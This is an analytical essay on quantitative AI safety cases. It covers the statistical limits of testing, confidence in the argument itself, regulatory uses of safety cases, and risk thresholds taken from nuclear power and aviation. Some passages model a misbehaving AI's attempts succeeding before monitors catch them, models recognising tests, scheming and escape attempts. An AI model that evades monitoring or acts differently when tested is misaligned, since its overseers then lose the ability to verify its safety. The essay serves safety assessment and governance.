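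The total risk a limit allows also depends on whether it applies to each machine or to all of them together. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss an aviation requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Across 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, they put the chance of at least one such failure at about 10%. An hourly limit for each machine lets the total risk grow with the fleet. If an AI limit worked this way, a developer could multiply the risk to the public by running more copies and still meet the limit. A yearly limit on the whole macrosystem prevents this, though it still doesn't account for the number of developers.

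### How much testing can support

If a system fails in a fraction p of trials, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, because a system with a 0.1% rate would get through that many only 5% of the time. The number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the rate, so a limit of one in a million needs about three million. If one failure occurs, the 0.1% limit needs about 4,700 trials in total.

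The trials also have to resemble real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes sorting test cases into classes and weighting the results by how often each class is expected to occur in operation. It also gives a formula for how many random cases testers need if they estimate the failure rate instead of requiring a run with no failures. By that formula, they need roughly 7,700 cases to show that the system meets the 0.1% limit if its true rate is half that.

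The evaluator's limit applies to the whole three-month deployment, so each trial must last three months, and 3,000 of them would take 750 years. Testing single copies is faster, but the developer would then have to show a failure rate of one in a billion, which takes three billion clean trials.

Tests are more useful for measuring how often attempts succeed. Suppose the developer stages 1,000 attempts and records ten successes and 190 catches. The estimated chance that a success comes before a catch is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.4% to 9%. The overall risk could then be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%, so even a test this large doesn't settle whether the deployment meets the limit. The calculation also assumes a 2% chance of a serious attempt. That figure rests largely on arguments about how the model behaves when nobody is testing it, and models increasingly recognise tests.

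Software engineers met the same obstacle decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers would expect to wait more than a million years for one machine to fail, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 machines side by side. Fixing bugs during testing does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli projected the falling failure rate of a program as programmers removed its first bugs. To reach the required rate, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

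How much redundancy reduces risk depends on whether failures are independent. Three teams could write the same program separately, and the computer could take a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, a system that runs once a second has about a one in a hundred million chance of failing each hour. Without independence, that chance could be as high as about 1%.

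Testing cannot establish the independence either. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail about once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. Testers could run them for a century and probably see no joint failure, yet the system would be hundreds of times less reliable than independence would imply. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independent versions would have. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so separate teams tend to get the same ones wrong. Something similar may explain why the AI judges were all wrong on the same 51 items.

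Littlewood and Strigini also worked out how much confidence a clean record should give. If a system has run for a time t₀ without failure, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance that it runs for a further time t without failure at t₀ / (t₀ + t). After one clean three-month window, the chance of another is only 50%. To reach 99.9%, the developer would need 999 clean windows, or about 250 years. This is less than the 750 years from the other method, but still impractical.

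A developer usually knows something about its system, so total ignorance is a harsh starting assumption. Littlewood and Strigini accept that good prior evidence can help, but doubt that it helps enough. By similar reasoning, a company whose method has worked on ten projects out of ten can expect it to work on the eleventh with a probability of 11/12, or about 92%. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a good development record and a long test without failures together give more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

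These results do not rule out measuring reliability in general. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can do it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. The example's AI limit of 0.1% over three months, or about five in ten million per hour, is also far looser than the flight computer's limit of one in ten billion per hour. The harder problem for AI is that there is only one deployment, in which both the assistants and their users keep changing, whereas testers can run 10,000 flight computers at once.

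Extrapolation can extend the results of a small test somewhat further. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, note that developers test models on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. Their method measures how likely each test query is to produce a dangerous answer, even when the model would probably refuse. It then fits a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extends it to a larger number of queries. When they used samples of 900 queries to forecast misuse across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

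This method is useful because it can reveal a danger before anyone has seen a failure. But a factor of ten is a wide margin around a 0.1% limit, and about a third of its forecasts of the worst query's risk were too low. It also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones.

### Doubt about the argument itself

Suppose the developer finds a much stronger argument and now puts the risk at one in ten million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is only the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is sound. The evaluator needs the overall probability:

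P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 5% risk of catastrophe if it is, the second term is 0.05%. The first term is only about 0.00001%, so the overall risk is about 5,000 times what the developer claimed. Improving the claim to one in a billion would barely change the total. With the same doubts, the risk in the earlier calculation rises from exactly 0.1% to about 0.15%, and the deployment no longer meets the threshold.

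A 1% chance of a serious flaw doesn't seem pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get doses wrong about 1–2% of the time. The chance of error also grows with the number of steps in an argument. One safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States had about 30 steps. A one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of error overall, far more than the risk of two in a billion per year that the argument was meant to establish.

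That argument turned out to have a gap. It relied partly on the fact that natural particle collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but people can only make this observation on a planet that has survived. Two researchers noticed the problem after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected risk estimate was even lower than the original, so a flawed argument doesn't mean that the system is dangerous, but experts can miss a flaw even when the stakes are as high as possible. An AI safety case relies on a much less mature science, so it is probably more likely to contain a flaw.

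Doubt about an argument can lower a moderate risk estimate as well as raise it, since a flawed argument could have overstated the risk. When the claimed risk is one in ten million, though, doubt can lower the estimate by at most that amount but can raise it far more. Ord and colleagues accept that no argument is perfect and some doubt always remains, but they note that a second, independent argument can reduce it. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000, and a 5% risk in that case adds only 0.0005%. A later safety study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider combined three arguments in this way, each covering the possibility that the previous ones were wrong.

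For AI, it is hard to find arguments that fail independently. A developer might argue that its safeguards would stop a misbehaving model and also that the model has no tendency to misbehave. If both arguments rely on tests that the model can recognise, one flaw could invalidate both. If the second argument is flawed in 30% of the cases where the first is, the remaining risk is 0.015%, thirty times higher than if the arguments were independent.

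The 5% is the least well-supported number in this calculation, because Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea how likely a disaster is if a safety argument is wrong. The evaluator can instead calculate how high that risk could be before the deployment exceeds the limit. With a 0.1% limit and a 1% chance of a flaw, the deployment can pass only if the risk given a flaw is below 10%. Experts may find it easier to debate whether the risk is below 10% than to produce an exact figure.

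### Putting a number on confidence

Barrett and colleagues distinguish the probability stated in a claim from confidence in the claim. A forecaster who predicts sunshine might be right 95% of the time. Similarly, a developer might be 95% confident that the risk is below 0.1%. This does not show that the overall risk is below 0.1%, because if the risk is 5% when the claim is wrong, the 5% chance that it is wrong contributes 0.25% on its own. Barrett and colleagues warn that 95% confidence may easily be too low for high-risk systems, and even that level was hard to reach for a safety case fragment with seven components.

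The component probabilities usually come from experts. Barrett and colleagues tested a version of the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting and combining expert estimates, using AI models instead of experts. This costs little and other people can repeat it, but the models may make the same errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The formula that reduced nine judges to 2.2 makes three such models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Newer models may do better, but agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right.

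Some specialists distrust the numbers. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate confidence scores to create an illusion of rigour, and recommends writing down the reasons for raising or dismissing each doubt. The creators of Assurance 2.0 recommend probabilities mainly for less critical systems. But not assessing confidence at all seems worse. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the ability to pursue hidden goals of its own. The reviewers found no analysis of how much confidence its claims needed. They recommend that developers at least identify the parts of their argument they consider weakest, which requires no probabilities.

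The calculation also needs to be updated as the deployment changes. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes a way to revise confidence while a system is running. Most AI risk models don't do this, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts. The models typically show one attack against one set of defences, although attackers and defenders both adapt. Most also assume that their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. Checking this assumption quickly gets harder as inputs are added, because five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45.

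Jackson and colleagues describe two other problems that are more serious for a catastrophe threshold. First, risk models cover only the scenarios that someone chose to include, so many of them probably give a lower bound on the total risk, whereas a safety case needs an upper bound. Second, flood models can be checked against flood records, but AI risk models can't be checked against experience because the catastrophes they describe have not happened.

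Jackson and colleagues still want developers to build these models and use the results as evidence in safety cases. They suggest running several models with different assumptions, and argue that agreement about which safeguard helps most may matter more than agreement about the exact risk. In the imaginary deployment, raising the catch rate from 19% to 39% would cut the chance that a success comes first from 5% to 2.5%. This would halve the risk whether the chance of a serious attempt was 2% or 20%, so the developer could justify buying better monitoring without knowing whether the deployment meets the limit.

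## A proposed yearly limit and how regulators could use it

The 0.1% limit in the worked calculation came from an example in the first major proposal for AI safety cases. In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, gave a far stricter example in another influential proposal. In their sketch of a safety case, a system is too dangerous if it has at least a one in ten million (10⁻⁷) chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people.

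The imaginary system is a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The developer pre-trains it on text from the web, using 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and then fine-tunes it on human feedback. Anyone with a free online account can use it, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to a staff member.

The developer makes an inability argument. It consults experts to choose red lines, which are levels of ability that would make a model dangerous, and then uses its own tests and the work of outside red-teamers to argue that the model is below all of them. The assistant that flags misuse is part of the system, but the argument doesn't rely on it, because the developer claims that the model could not do serious harm even if it tried.

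None of this evidence measures a risk of one in ten million. Even if the model fails every task in a hacking test, the developer still needs a reason to think a model this weak would cause a thousand deaths less than once in ten million years. In the sketch, that reason would have to come from the experts who chose the red lines, and it is hard to see what experience they could base it on.

### A case that expires when the model improves

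The sketch has no calendar date on which the case runs out. Instead, the developer allows for two kinds of improvement after release. One is a year of expected gains from better prompting and better scaffolding, which is software around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in stages. The other is further training, with up to 10% of the compute (computing power) that went into pre-training. The developer has to show that the model would stay below the red lines even after these gains. Once the improvements exceed either allowance, the developer needs a new safety case. (The sketch actually says "over 10%", but an allowance with no upper end could never run out, so 10% seems the sensible reading.)

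The safety case would expire once the model has made the gains the developer expected over a year, which could take more or less than a year. Suppose the developer expects better scaffolding to raise the model's score on a set of hacking tasks from 20% to 30% within twelve months. If users' tools raise it to 30% in four months, the case expires then. If progress is slow, the case could last two years. A fixed expiry date would come too late if progress were fast and would force an unnecessary review if it were slow.

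Recent years have looked more like the fast world. A two-year safety case from October 2024 would have still been in force when several developers could no longer make the inability argument for new models on biological weapons, and OpenAI could no longer make it on hacking. Those new models needed their own safety cases, and the release of a better model doesn't change an old model's weights. But the better model can write scaffolding for the old one or generate data to train it on, so rapid progress elsewhere can still use up the old model's allowance.

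Expiry by capability is harder to check than expiry by date, because someone has to detect the gains. To know whether a model has reached the limit of a year's worth of gains, the developer must keep searching for better prompts and tools. A developer that wants to avoid writing a new case has a reason to search less thoroughly, and users who find a powerful technique may keep it to themselves.

Training compute is easier to count, at least while the developer controls the weights, but it is a crude measure of ability. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, usually comes after pre-training, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that it should receive a larger share of compute as the total budget grows. A single ordinary update could therefore eventually exceed the 10% allowance. But a small amount of fine-tuning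 can weaken a model's safeguards while using almost none of the allowance. The developer would also need to add updates together, since five updates of 3% each would otherwise exceed the allowance without triggering a new safety case.

Neither allowance covers changes outside the model, such as a much larger group of users or a cut in the number of human reviewers. Buhl and colleagues want each safety case to list the changes that would require an update, and they also mention fixed periods, regular reviews and triggers such as a new jailbreak. It seems best for a case to expire on a fixed date or when the model exceeds its allowance, whichever comes first. The fixed date provides some protection against improvements that nobody measured.

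### Ten thousand times stricter

For a one-year deployment window, 0.1% is 10,000 times higher than one in ten million. If the 0.1% applies to a three-month window that the evaluator keeps renewing, the yearly risk is about 40,000 times higher. The two limits cover slightly different events, because Clymer and colleagues also count billions of dollars of damage as a catastrophe, but that difference is small compared with a factor of 10,000.

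Suppose regulators approve twenty systems and each runs for fifty years, with a yearly risk of catastrophe exactly at the limit and independent of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 63% if the limit is 0.1% a year, and about 0.01% if it is one in ten million a year.

Both figures are examples rather than policy proposals, so the difference between them isn't a dispute over how strict to be. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% in brackets, in a sentence explaining that a safety case needs a threshold. Buhl and colleagues give their figure in a table showing what each part of a safety case might look like when filled in, and add that they don't claim such a case would be "sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems". They expect the regulator to set the objective in a regulated industry, and think early AI safety cases may have to use a qualitative aim, or capability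 thresholds as a substitute for risk. In a later paper, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute still list how to specify the top-level claim among the things that nobody yet knows.

The choice would matter a great deal in practice, though, because it may be impossible to show that a capable model meets the stricter limit. By the rule of three from the worked calculation, a developer would need about 30 million year-long trials without a catastrophe. Doubt about the argument itself is an even bigger obstacle. If the argument has a 1% chance of being seriously flawed, the risk of catastrophe given that flaw can be as high as 10% under the 0.1% limit, but only one in 100,000 under a limit of one in ten million.

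That may be possible for a very weak model. Clymer and colleagues mention GPT-2, an early language model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe even if the argument for its safety is wrong. For a model that can break into well-protected computer systems, a mistake in the argument could easily leave a risk far above one in 100,000. A regulator who adopted the stricter limit would in effect ban such models until the science improved. That might be the right policy, but the regulator should choose it openly.

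### What a regulator could do with the document

Buhl and colleagues describe several ways to use safety cases in regulation, and they give the regulator very different amounts of power.

The mildest option is to collect information. Developers would have to submit a safety case when they deploy a frontier model, but the regulator could not block the deployment or punish a developer for a weak argument. Officials would get practice reading safety cases and could use what they learned to write rules for less advanced systems. If the cases revealed a serious danger, the government could add enforcement powers later. This seems a sensible way to start, although it gives no protection against a developer who submits a poor case and deploys anyway.

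A regulator could instead require approval before deployment, as regulators already do for nuclear plants, petrochemical sites and railways. A developer whose risk estimate was even slightly above the limit could not deploy. Someone would also have to decide in advance what counts as a catastrophe, how long approval lasts and which changes end it.

The third use comes after something has gone wrong, when a regulator could examine the safety case to judge whether the developer was negligent in deploying the model. The probability in the case would then do little to help the developer. Suppose that before the disaster a regulator was 99% sure that the yearly risk was one in ten million, and gave a 1% chance that it was one in a hundred. After a disaster in the first year, the higher figure would be about 1,000 times as likely as the lower one to be right. A wrong estimate isn't necessarily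 negligent, so the useful parts of the document would be the assumptions, the tests behind them and any warnings that managers dismissed.

The threat of liability gives developers a reason to check their safety cases carefully, but also a reason to leave out doubts. If a regulator mainly wants to learn, promising not to use safety cases as evidence may make developers franker, but it would also make the documents less useful after an accident.

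All of this assumes a regulator that can judge a safety case. Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute think safety cases are currently most useful for decisions inside companies. For example, when someone posts a new jailbreak on social media, staff responding to it could check whether the existing safety case covers it.

### Safety cases or specific rules

A government could also enforce safety through specific rules instead of safety cases. For example, it might require every developer to run a particular set of hacking tests and protect model weights in a particular way. Buhl and colleagues compare the two approaches and find that neither is generally better.

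Flexibility is the main advantage of safety cases. Tests can become too easy, as some of Anthropic's did. A rule that named such tests would keep requiring them until officials changed it, and developers would have little reason to invent better ones. With a safety case, a developer can switch to a new test as soon as it can explain why that test is better.

Safety cases also make the developer responsible for working out what is safe enough. Under specific rules, the regulator has to work this out, usually with less money, less information and fewer experts. Even a broad duty to share information may not give regulators everything developers know, because some of it is hard to write down.

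Rules are easier to apply consistently. It is fairly clear whether a company ran a required test, whereas two competent reviewers could disagree about whether an argument is convincing. Outsiders can also read a rule and see whether the regulator enforces it, but they may never see a safety case, which can be long, technical and full of trade secrets. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators publish guidance, explain individual decisions and submit to audits, though these measures would only partly make up for the secrecy.

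Rules take a lot of work to write and keep up to date, but usually little work to follow and check. A safety case takes more work for the developer, and the regulator has to review each one individually. The extra work should be smaller for companies that already manage their risks well, since they mostly have to organise and document what they do. Templates could reduce it further.

It is less clear which approach is easier to game. A company can satisfy a rule through a loophole, or get a weak safety case past a tired reviewer. A weak safety case could still get through under a numerical limit. A developer that estimates a risk of one in a million could lower the estimate to one in ten million by assuming a tenth as many capable attackers, and the reviewer might have no good evidence against the new figure.

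Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is a risk whether regulators set rules or review safety cases. Companies may find it easier to lobby against a proposed rule than to influence the review of a safety case. But case reviews leave more room for favours, and officials who never have to work out what good practice is may come to depend on the companies for expertise. Buhl and colleagues count the small number of frontier developers in favour of safety cases because it keeps the number of reviews manageable, but it also means that the same officials would deal with the same few companies year after year.

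Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases for the most dangerous frontier systems because rules for these systems are very hard to write and their developers can afford the work. They would add specific rules where people understand the risks well. They are persuasive that good rules are hard to write, but if experts can't say in advance what would make a model safe, reviewers may not recognise a good safety argument. Buhl and colleagues partly accept this. They suggest that review bodies begin by giving advice, that regulators may want to wait until they can set clearer expectations, and that governments may have to pay unusually high salaries to hire good reviewers.

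### Turning arguments into fixed standards

Turning the arguments that work into rules can make reviews more consistent. Clymer and colleagues recommend developing guidelines for safety cases into "hard standards", clear requirements that a developer either meets or doesn't. In one place they say to do this "where appropriate", and in another "to the greatest extent possible". Their example from aviation is a requirement that a navigation system locate the aircraft to within ten nautical miles with a specified reliability.

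Clymer and colleagues' AI example is a rule Anthropic adopted in 2023, which said the company would take specific measures to protect a model's weights if the model could survive and copy itself on the internet. They support the rule with a short argument that a model is probably safe if it can't replicate by itself, or if its weights are secure and the developer monitors its actions well enough. They want every hard standard to be explicitly connected to an argument like this.

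Feakins and colleagues reject the recommendation because they think hard standards are static, while a safety case has to change along with the system and its setting. Regulators turned to safety cases because they wanted companies to reason about their own systems, so making the results into fixed rules removes the reason for having safety cases.

Anthropic's rule partly supports this objection. A model that cannot copy itself might still be able to help a novice make a biological weapon, so it would satisfy the first half of the short argument without being safe. The 10% training allowance could fail similarly if regulators made it permanent and reinforcement learning continued to grow. But the Anthropic example also supports Clymer and colleagues, because a reader can spot the gap only when the argument is presented alongside the rule.

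The two positions are closer than they first appear. Feakins and colleagues consider the lack of industry standards one of the biggest obstacles to AI safety cases, because it leaves developers with no agreed obligations from which to derive detailed requirements. They suggest borrowing from safety integrity levels, which engineers use to set how much a protective system must reduce a risk. Carmakers already have a version in the international standard ISO 26262. Feakins and colleagues would like standards for the individual hazards behind AI companies' capability thresholds.

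People still disagree about whether meeting a standard should be enough. A sensible compromise would treat standards as minimum requirements. A regulator could require every developer to protect its model weights to a certain level, and still require each one to argue that this level is adequate for its own model. Buhl and colleagues suggest that, as the frontier moves on, regulators could replace safety cases with precise rules for systems at a level of capability they have come to understand. This should work better for ordinary products than for open-ended agents, because an old model with new tools may no longer behave like the system the regulator studied.

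### Safety cases that change during use

Both sides agree that somebody must keep checking a system after release. Buhl and colleagues want developers to start the safety case when they design the system, then track whether its claims hold up in use. In their example, if the case assumes a success rate for a method of training a model to refuse harmful requests, the developer should compare that rate with the actual one.

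A small change in such a measurement can overturn a safety case with a strict limit. Suppose the developer allots 0.4 of its yearly risk limit of one in ten million to biological weapons, assuming that the model refuses 99% of dangerous requests. If the real figure is 97%, three times as many requests get through. If the risk rises in proportion, biological weapons alone now account for 1.2 in ten million, which exceeds the limit for the whole deployment. To learn the real figure, the developer has to inspect a sample of ordinary traffic or send test requests of its own, because a count of refusals leaves out the dangerous requests that went unnoticed.

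In 2024 Cârlan and colleagues proposed a system to partly automate these updates. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, their "dynamic safety case" links claims to live measurements called safety performance indicators, so that a change in the system leads to a review of the claims that depend on it. They demonstrated the idea on a safety case about hacking. *A Structured Approach* adds three tools: a builder that developers would use to update the case after each test or design change, a validator that a government body or accredited outsider would use to check it, and a registry that would store the approved versions.

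This would be especially useful for a company that builds a product on someone else's model, because the supplier might change the model without notice, leaving the company with evidence about a system that no longer exists. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) proposes a simpler version for workplace agents. The operator lists everything an agent depends on, including its model, tools and permissions, and repeats a set of checks on a schedule or whenever one of them changes. The checks are meant to catch ordinary breakdowns, but a developer could use the same list to decide when to reopen a safety case.

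Some of this already happens in narrower fields. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running AI systems responsibly, describes an automotive system called SMIRK that combines a safety case with a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. It also describes a programme that tracks the performance of medical imaging AI across several healthcare facilities and lets clinical administrators review cases where performance has dropped.

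Medical imaging staff have many chances to find mistakes, but an AI developer can't find its own by waiting for thousand-death disasters to become more frequent. It can only monitor more common events, such as jailbreaks, missed warnings and attempts to escape a test environment. The developer must then explain in its safety case how these events relate to a catastrophe, and live data may not reveal a mistake in that explanation.

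Automatic updates could also make a bad case harder to reject. If a measurement gets worse and the developer changes the claim to fit it, the document will always look up to date. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance which results suspend the deployment, and keep the power to restart it. A registry would help enforce this, because an auditor could compare versions of the case and see whether the developer had repaired a safeguard or only lowered the standard it had to meet.

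## Numerical risk limits in nuclear power and aviation

The two example limits for AI, 0.1% and one in ten million a year, were given without reasons. Nuclear and aviation regulators have published their limits and much of their reasoning. Some of that reasoning uses accident records, but a good deal of it is judgement.

### Three bands for the risk to one person

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on how much nuclear risk was tolerable. HSE regulates workplace safety and at that time also licensed nuclear sites. The guidelines appeared in HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which the regulator revised in 1992 after public comments and a second inquiry. They sort risks into three bands:

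- Unacceptable: the regulator refuses the risk altogether.
- Tolerable: people will live with the risk for the sake of some benefit, provided the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable.
- Broadly acceptable: the risk is so small that it would be unreasonable to demand costly improvements.

For a member of the public, a yearly risk of death from any one large plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For a worker, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000.

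HSE started with workers, for whom accident figures suggested that a 1 in 1,000 risk of death a year was about the most that any large group ordinarily accepted, including coalface miners and roofers. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced more. HSE then reasoned that the limit for the public should be at least ten times lower. This happened to match the average risk of dying in traffic. The lower boundary is about the risk of electrocution at home, which doesn't change how people behave.

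The record supports the worker limit fairly well, but the factor of ten is a judgement. Miners get paid for their risk and have some choice about it, whereas a power station's neighbours may have neither. HSE noted that people demand much lower levels of risk when others impose it, but no statistic shows how much lower.

The bands now apply well beyond nuclear power. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* reports that commenters on a draft welcomed the extension to other industries. The Office for Nuclear Regulation still uses the same two figures for accidents that could kill someone outside a nuclear site. Each figure is the yearly chance that one particular person dies, counting every facility on the site together, so if a company builds a second reactor beside the first, the two must fit within the same limit.

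Below the lower figure, inspectors can stop asking for improvements, but the law still requires the operator to make any that are reasonably practicable.

### A separate limit for large accidents

A limit on individual risk does not restrict how many people one accident can kill. Suppose 10,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in a million yearly chance of dying because of it. That could mean an average of one death every century, or one accident every million years that kills all 10,000.

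The Office for Nuclear Regulation therefore has a second target, for accidents that kill 100 or more people. The total chance of such an accident at a site should be below 1 in 100,000 a year, and ideally below 1 in ten million. The count includes deaths from cancer over the next 100 years, but only in the British population.

To find a tolerable figure for large accidents, HSE looked at other disasters Britain had taken precautions against. The designers of the Thames Barrier had to keep the chance of a freak tide flowing over it below 1 in 1,000 a year. At Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames, safety improvements had cut the estimated chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE concluded that 1 in 1,000 a year was perhaps the most people would tolerate for a major disaster when they had little choice. They could reasonably demand a lower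 risk from nuclear power, because they could choose not to have it.

In 1990, Michael Barnes, who led the inquiry into a new station at Hinkley Point, supplied the stricter figure of 1 in 100,000 a year. Twenty reactors at that level would have a combined risk of about 1 in 5,000 a year, the same as Canvey Island. The comparison offers only limited reassurance, because the Canvey figure was itself calculated rather than based on a count of past disasters.

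A yearly target can also permit short periods of high risk. Suppose an AI developer turns off its monitoring for a week to test a model, which raises the risk of catastrophe to a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year. The week adds only about 1 in 50,000 to the year's total, so the test fits within a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000. The Office for Nuclear Regulation would not accept this argument from a reactor operator. Under its principles, a safety case should not rely solely on averaging risk over a longer period. Except in special circumstances, operators should also avoid any short-term risk that would exceed the upper limit if it continued. An AI regulator could copy this rule by limiting the rate of risk at any moment as well as the total for the deployment window.

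### One in a billion per flight hour

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a more elaborate scheme for the systems on large aircraft. Engineers list the possible failure conditions, which are dangerous states such as the loss of every flight display, and classify each by its worst effects. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) pairs each class with a probability:

| Severity | Typical effects | Highest accepted probability per flight hour |
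|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

The last figure comes from British work on Concorde in the 1960s. Regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly 10% of them to failures in aircraft systems. They therefore wanted such failures to cause fewer than one severe accident per ten million hours. Checking the total risk from all hazards proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one in a billion per flight hour.

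Only the first of these numbers came from an overall accident rate. The 10% was a rough estimate, and the 100 was a convenient assumption. The limit has nevertheless remained in use for half a century because, according to the FAA, aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service.

The unit is easy to misread. One in a billion applies to one failure condition during one average flight hour. An aircraft with 100 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, that flies 3,000 hours a year would have about a 1 in 3,300 chance of a catastrophic failure each year. This is some thirty times higher than the 1 in 100,000 a year for a British nuclear site, although the aviation figure looks 10,000 times stricter. (The outcomes differ too, since the nuclear target concerns at least 100 deaths.)

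The FAA also says that its figures are not goals for the accident rate and that meeting them is not enough. If experience suggests that a catastrophic failure can occur, a calculated probability of one in a billion does not override that evidence. With a few narrow exceptions, a design must not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the engineers think that failure is.

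### Why the limit must fall faster than deaths rise

An accident that kills ten people once in 100,000 years and one that kills 1,000 people once in ten million years both cause an average of 0.0001 deaths a year. A regulator who cared only about the expected number of deaths would treat the two alike, and would set a frequency limit ten times stricter for an accident that killed ten times as many people.

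Many people think one disaster with 1,000 deaths is worse than 100 accidents with ten deaths each. If the regulator shares this view, the accepted probability has to fall more than tenfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold. The Dutch nuclear industry has a rule of this kind, which Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. The highest accepted probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people is 10⁻⁵/N² a year.

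| Deaths | Limit that keeps expected deaths equal | Dutch limit | Expected deaths a year at the Dutch limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion | 0.000001 |

The Dutch rule treats one accident with 1,000 deaths as being as serious as 10,000 accidents with ten deaths each, which would kill 100,000 people in total. This weighting is hard to justify by deaths alone, but a large nuclear accident also ruins land and forces people from their homes. The Office for Nuclear Regulation uses its 100-death target partly as a stand-in for this wider damage.

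British policy on chemical plants is less clear. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes advice that decisions about the cost of precautions should take account of the possibility of many people dying in one accident. Yet HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes a policy of not enforcing reductions in purely societal risks, which matter only because of the number of people who could die together. The limits in the aviation table get 100 times stricter at each of the last three steps, but the top category starts at two deaths, so a failure that kills two people has the same limit as one that kills 300.

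Regulators set very different limits on the risk of large accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The one in ten million example for AI is towards the lenient end of that range. Regulators agree much more on individual risk, for which many use a limit of one in a million a year. Koessler and colleagues suggest this may be because regulators copied one another.

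### How a limit could inform decisions about AI

Koessler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that regulators have chosen limits in three main ways. Some look at the risks people already accept, as HSE did with traffic and dangerous jobs. Most seem to copy another industry or country. A few weigh costs against benefits, and Koessler and colleagues think this may be necessary for AI because no other industry offers comparable benefits.

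Their main example of the third method is shipping. Maritime regulators calculated aviation's benefit per death, using company revenue to measure benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. For AI, measuring benefit by revenue would leave out benefits such as scientific discoveries that earn the developer little money. It would also, oddly, let a company accept more deaths as its sales grew.

The best argument for a numerical limit is that it applies directly to harm, while a capability threshold is only a proxy. Two capability thresholds that sound similar may allow very different risks. If a company measured the risks from hacking and biological weapons in expected deaths, it could see which needed more spending on safeguards. A limit also leaves the company free to find better safeguards, and it connects the risk estimate to a decision. If the company sets the limit in advance, managers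 can't wait to see the estimate before deciding what risk is acceptable.

But managers who can't move the limit have a stronger reason to lower the estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking outside assessors to judge only one step each. For biological weapons, one person might estimate how much the model helps with acquiring a pathogen and another how much it helps with releasing it. This should make it harder to aim for a particular total, although someone at the company still chooses the steps and combines the answers.

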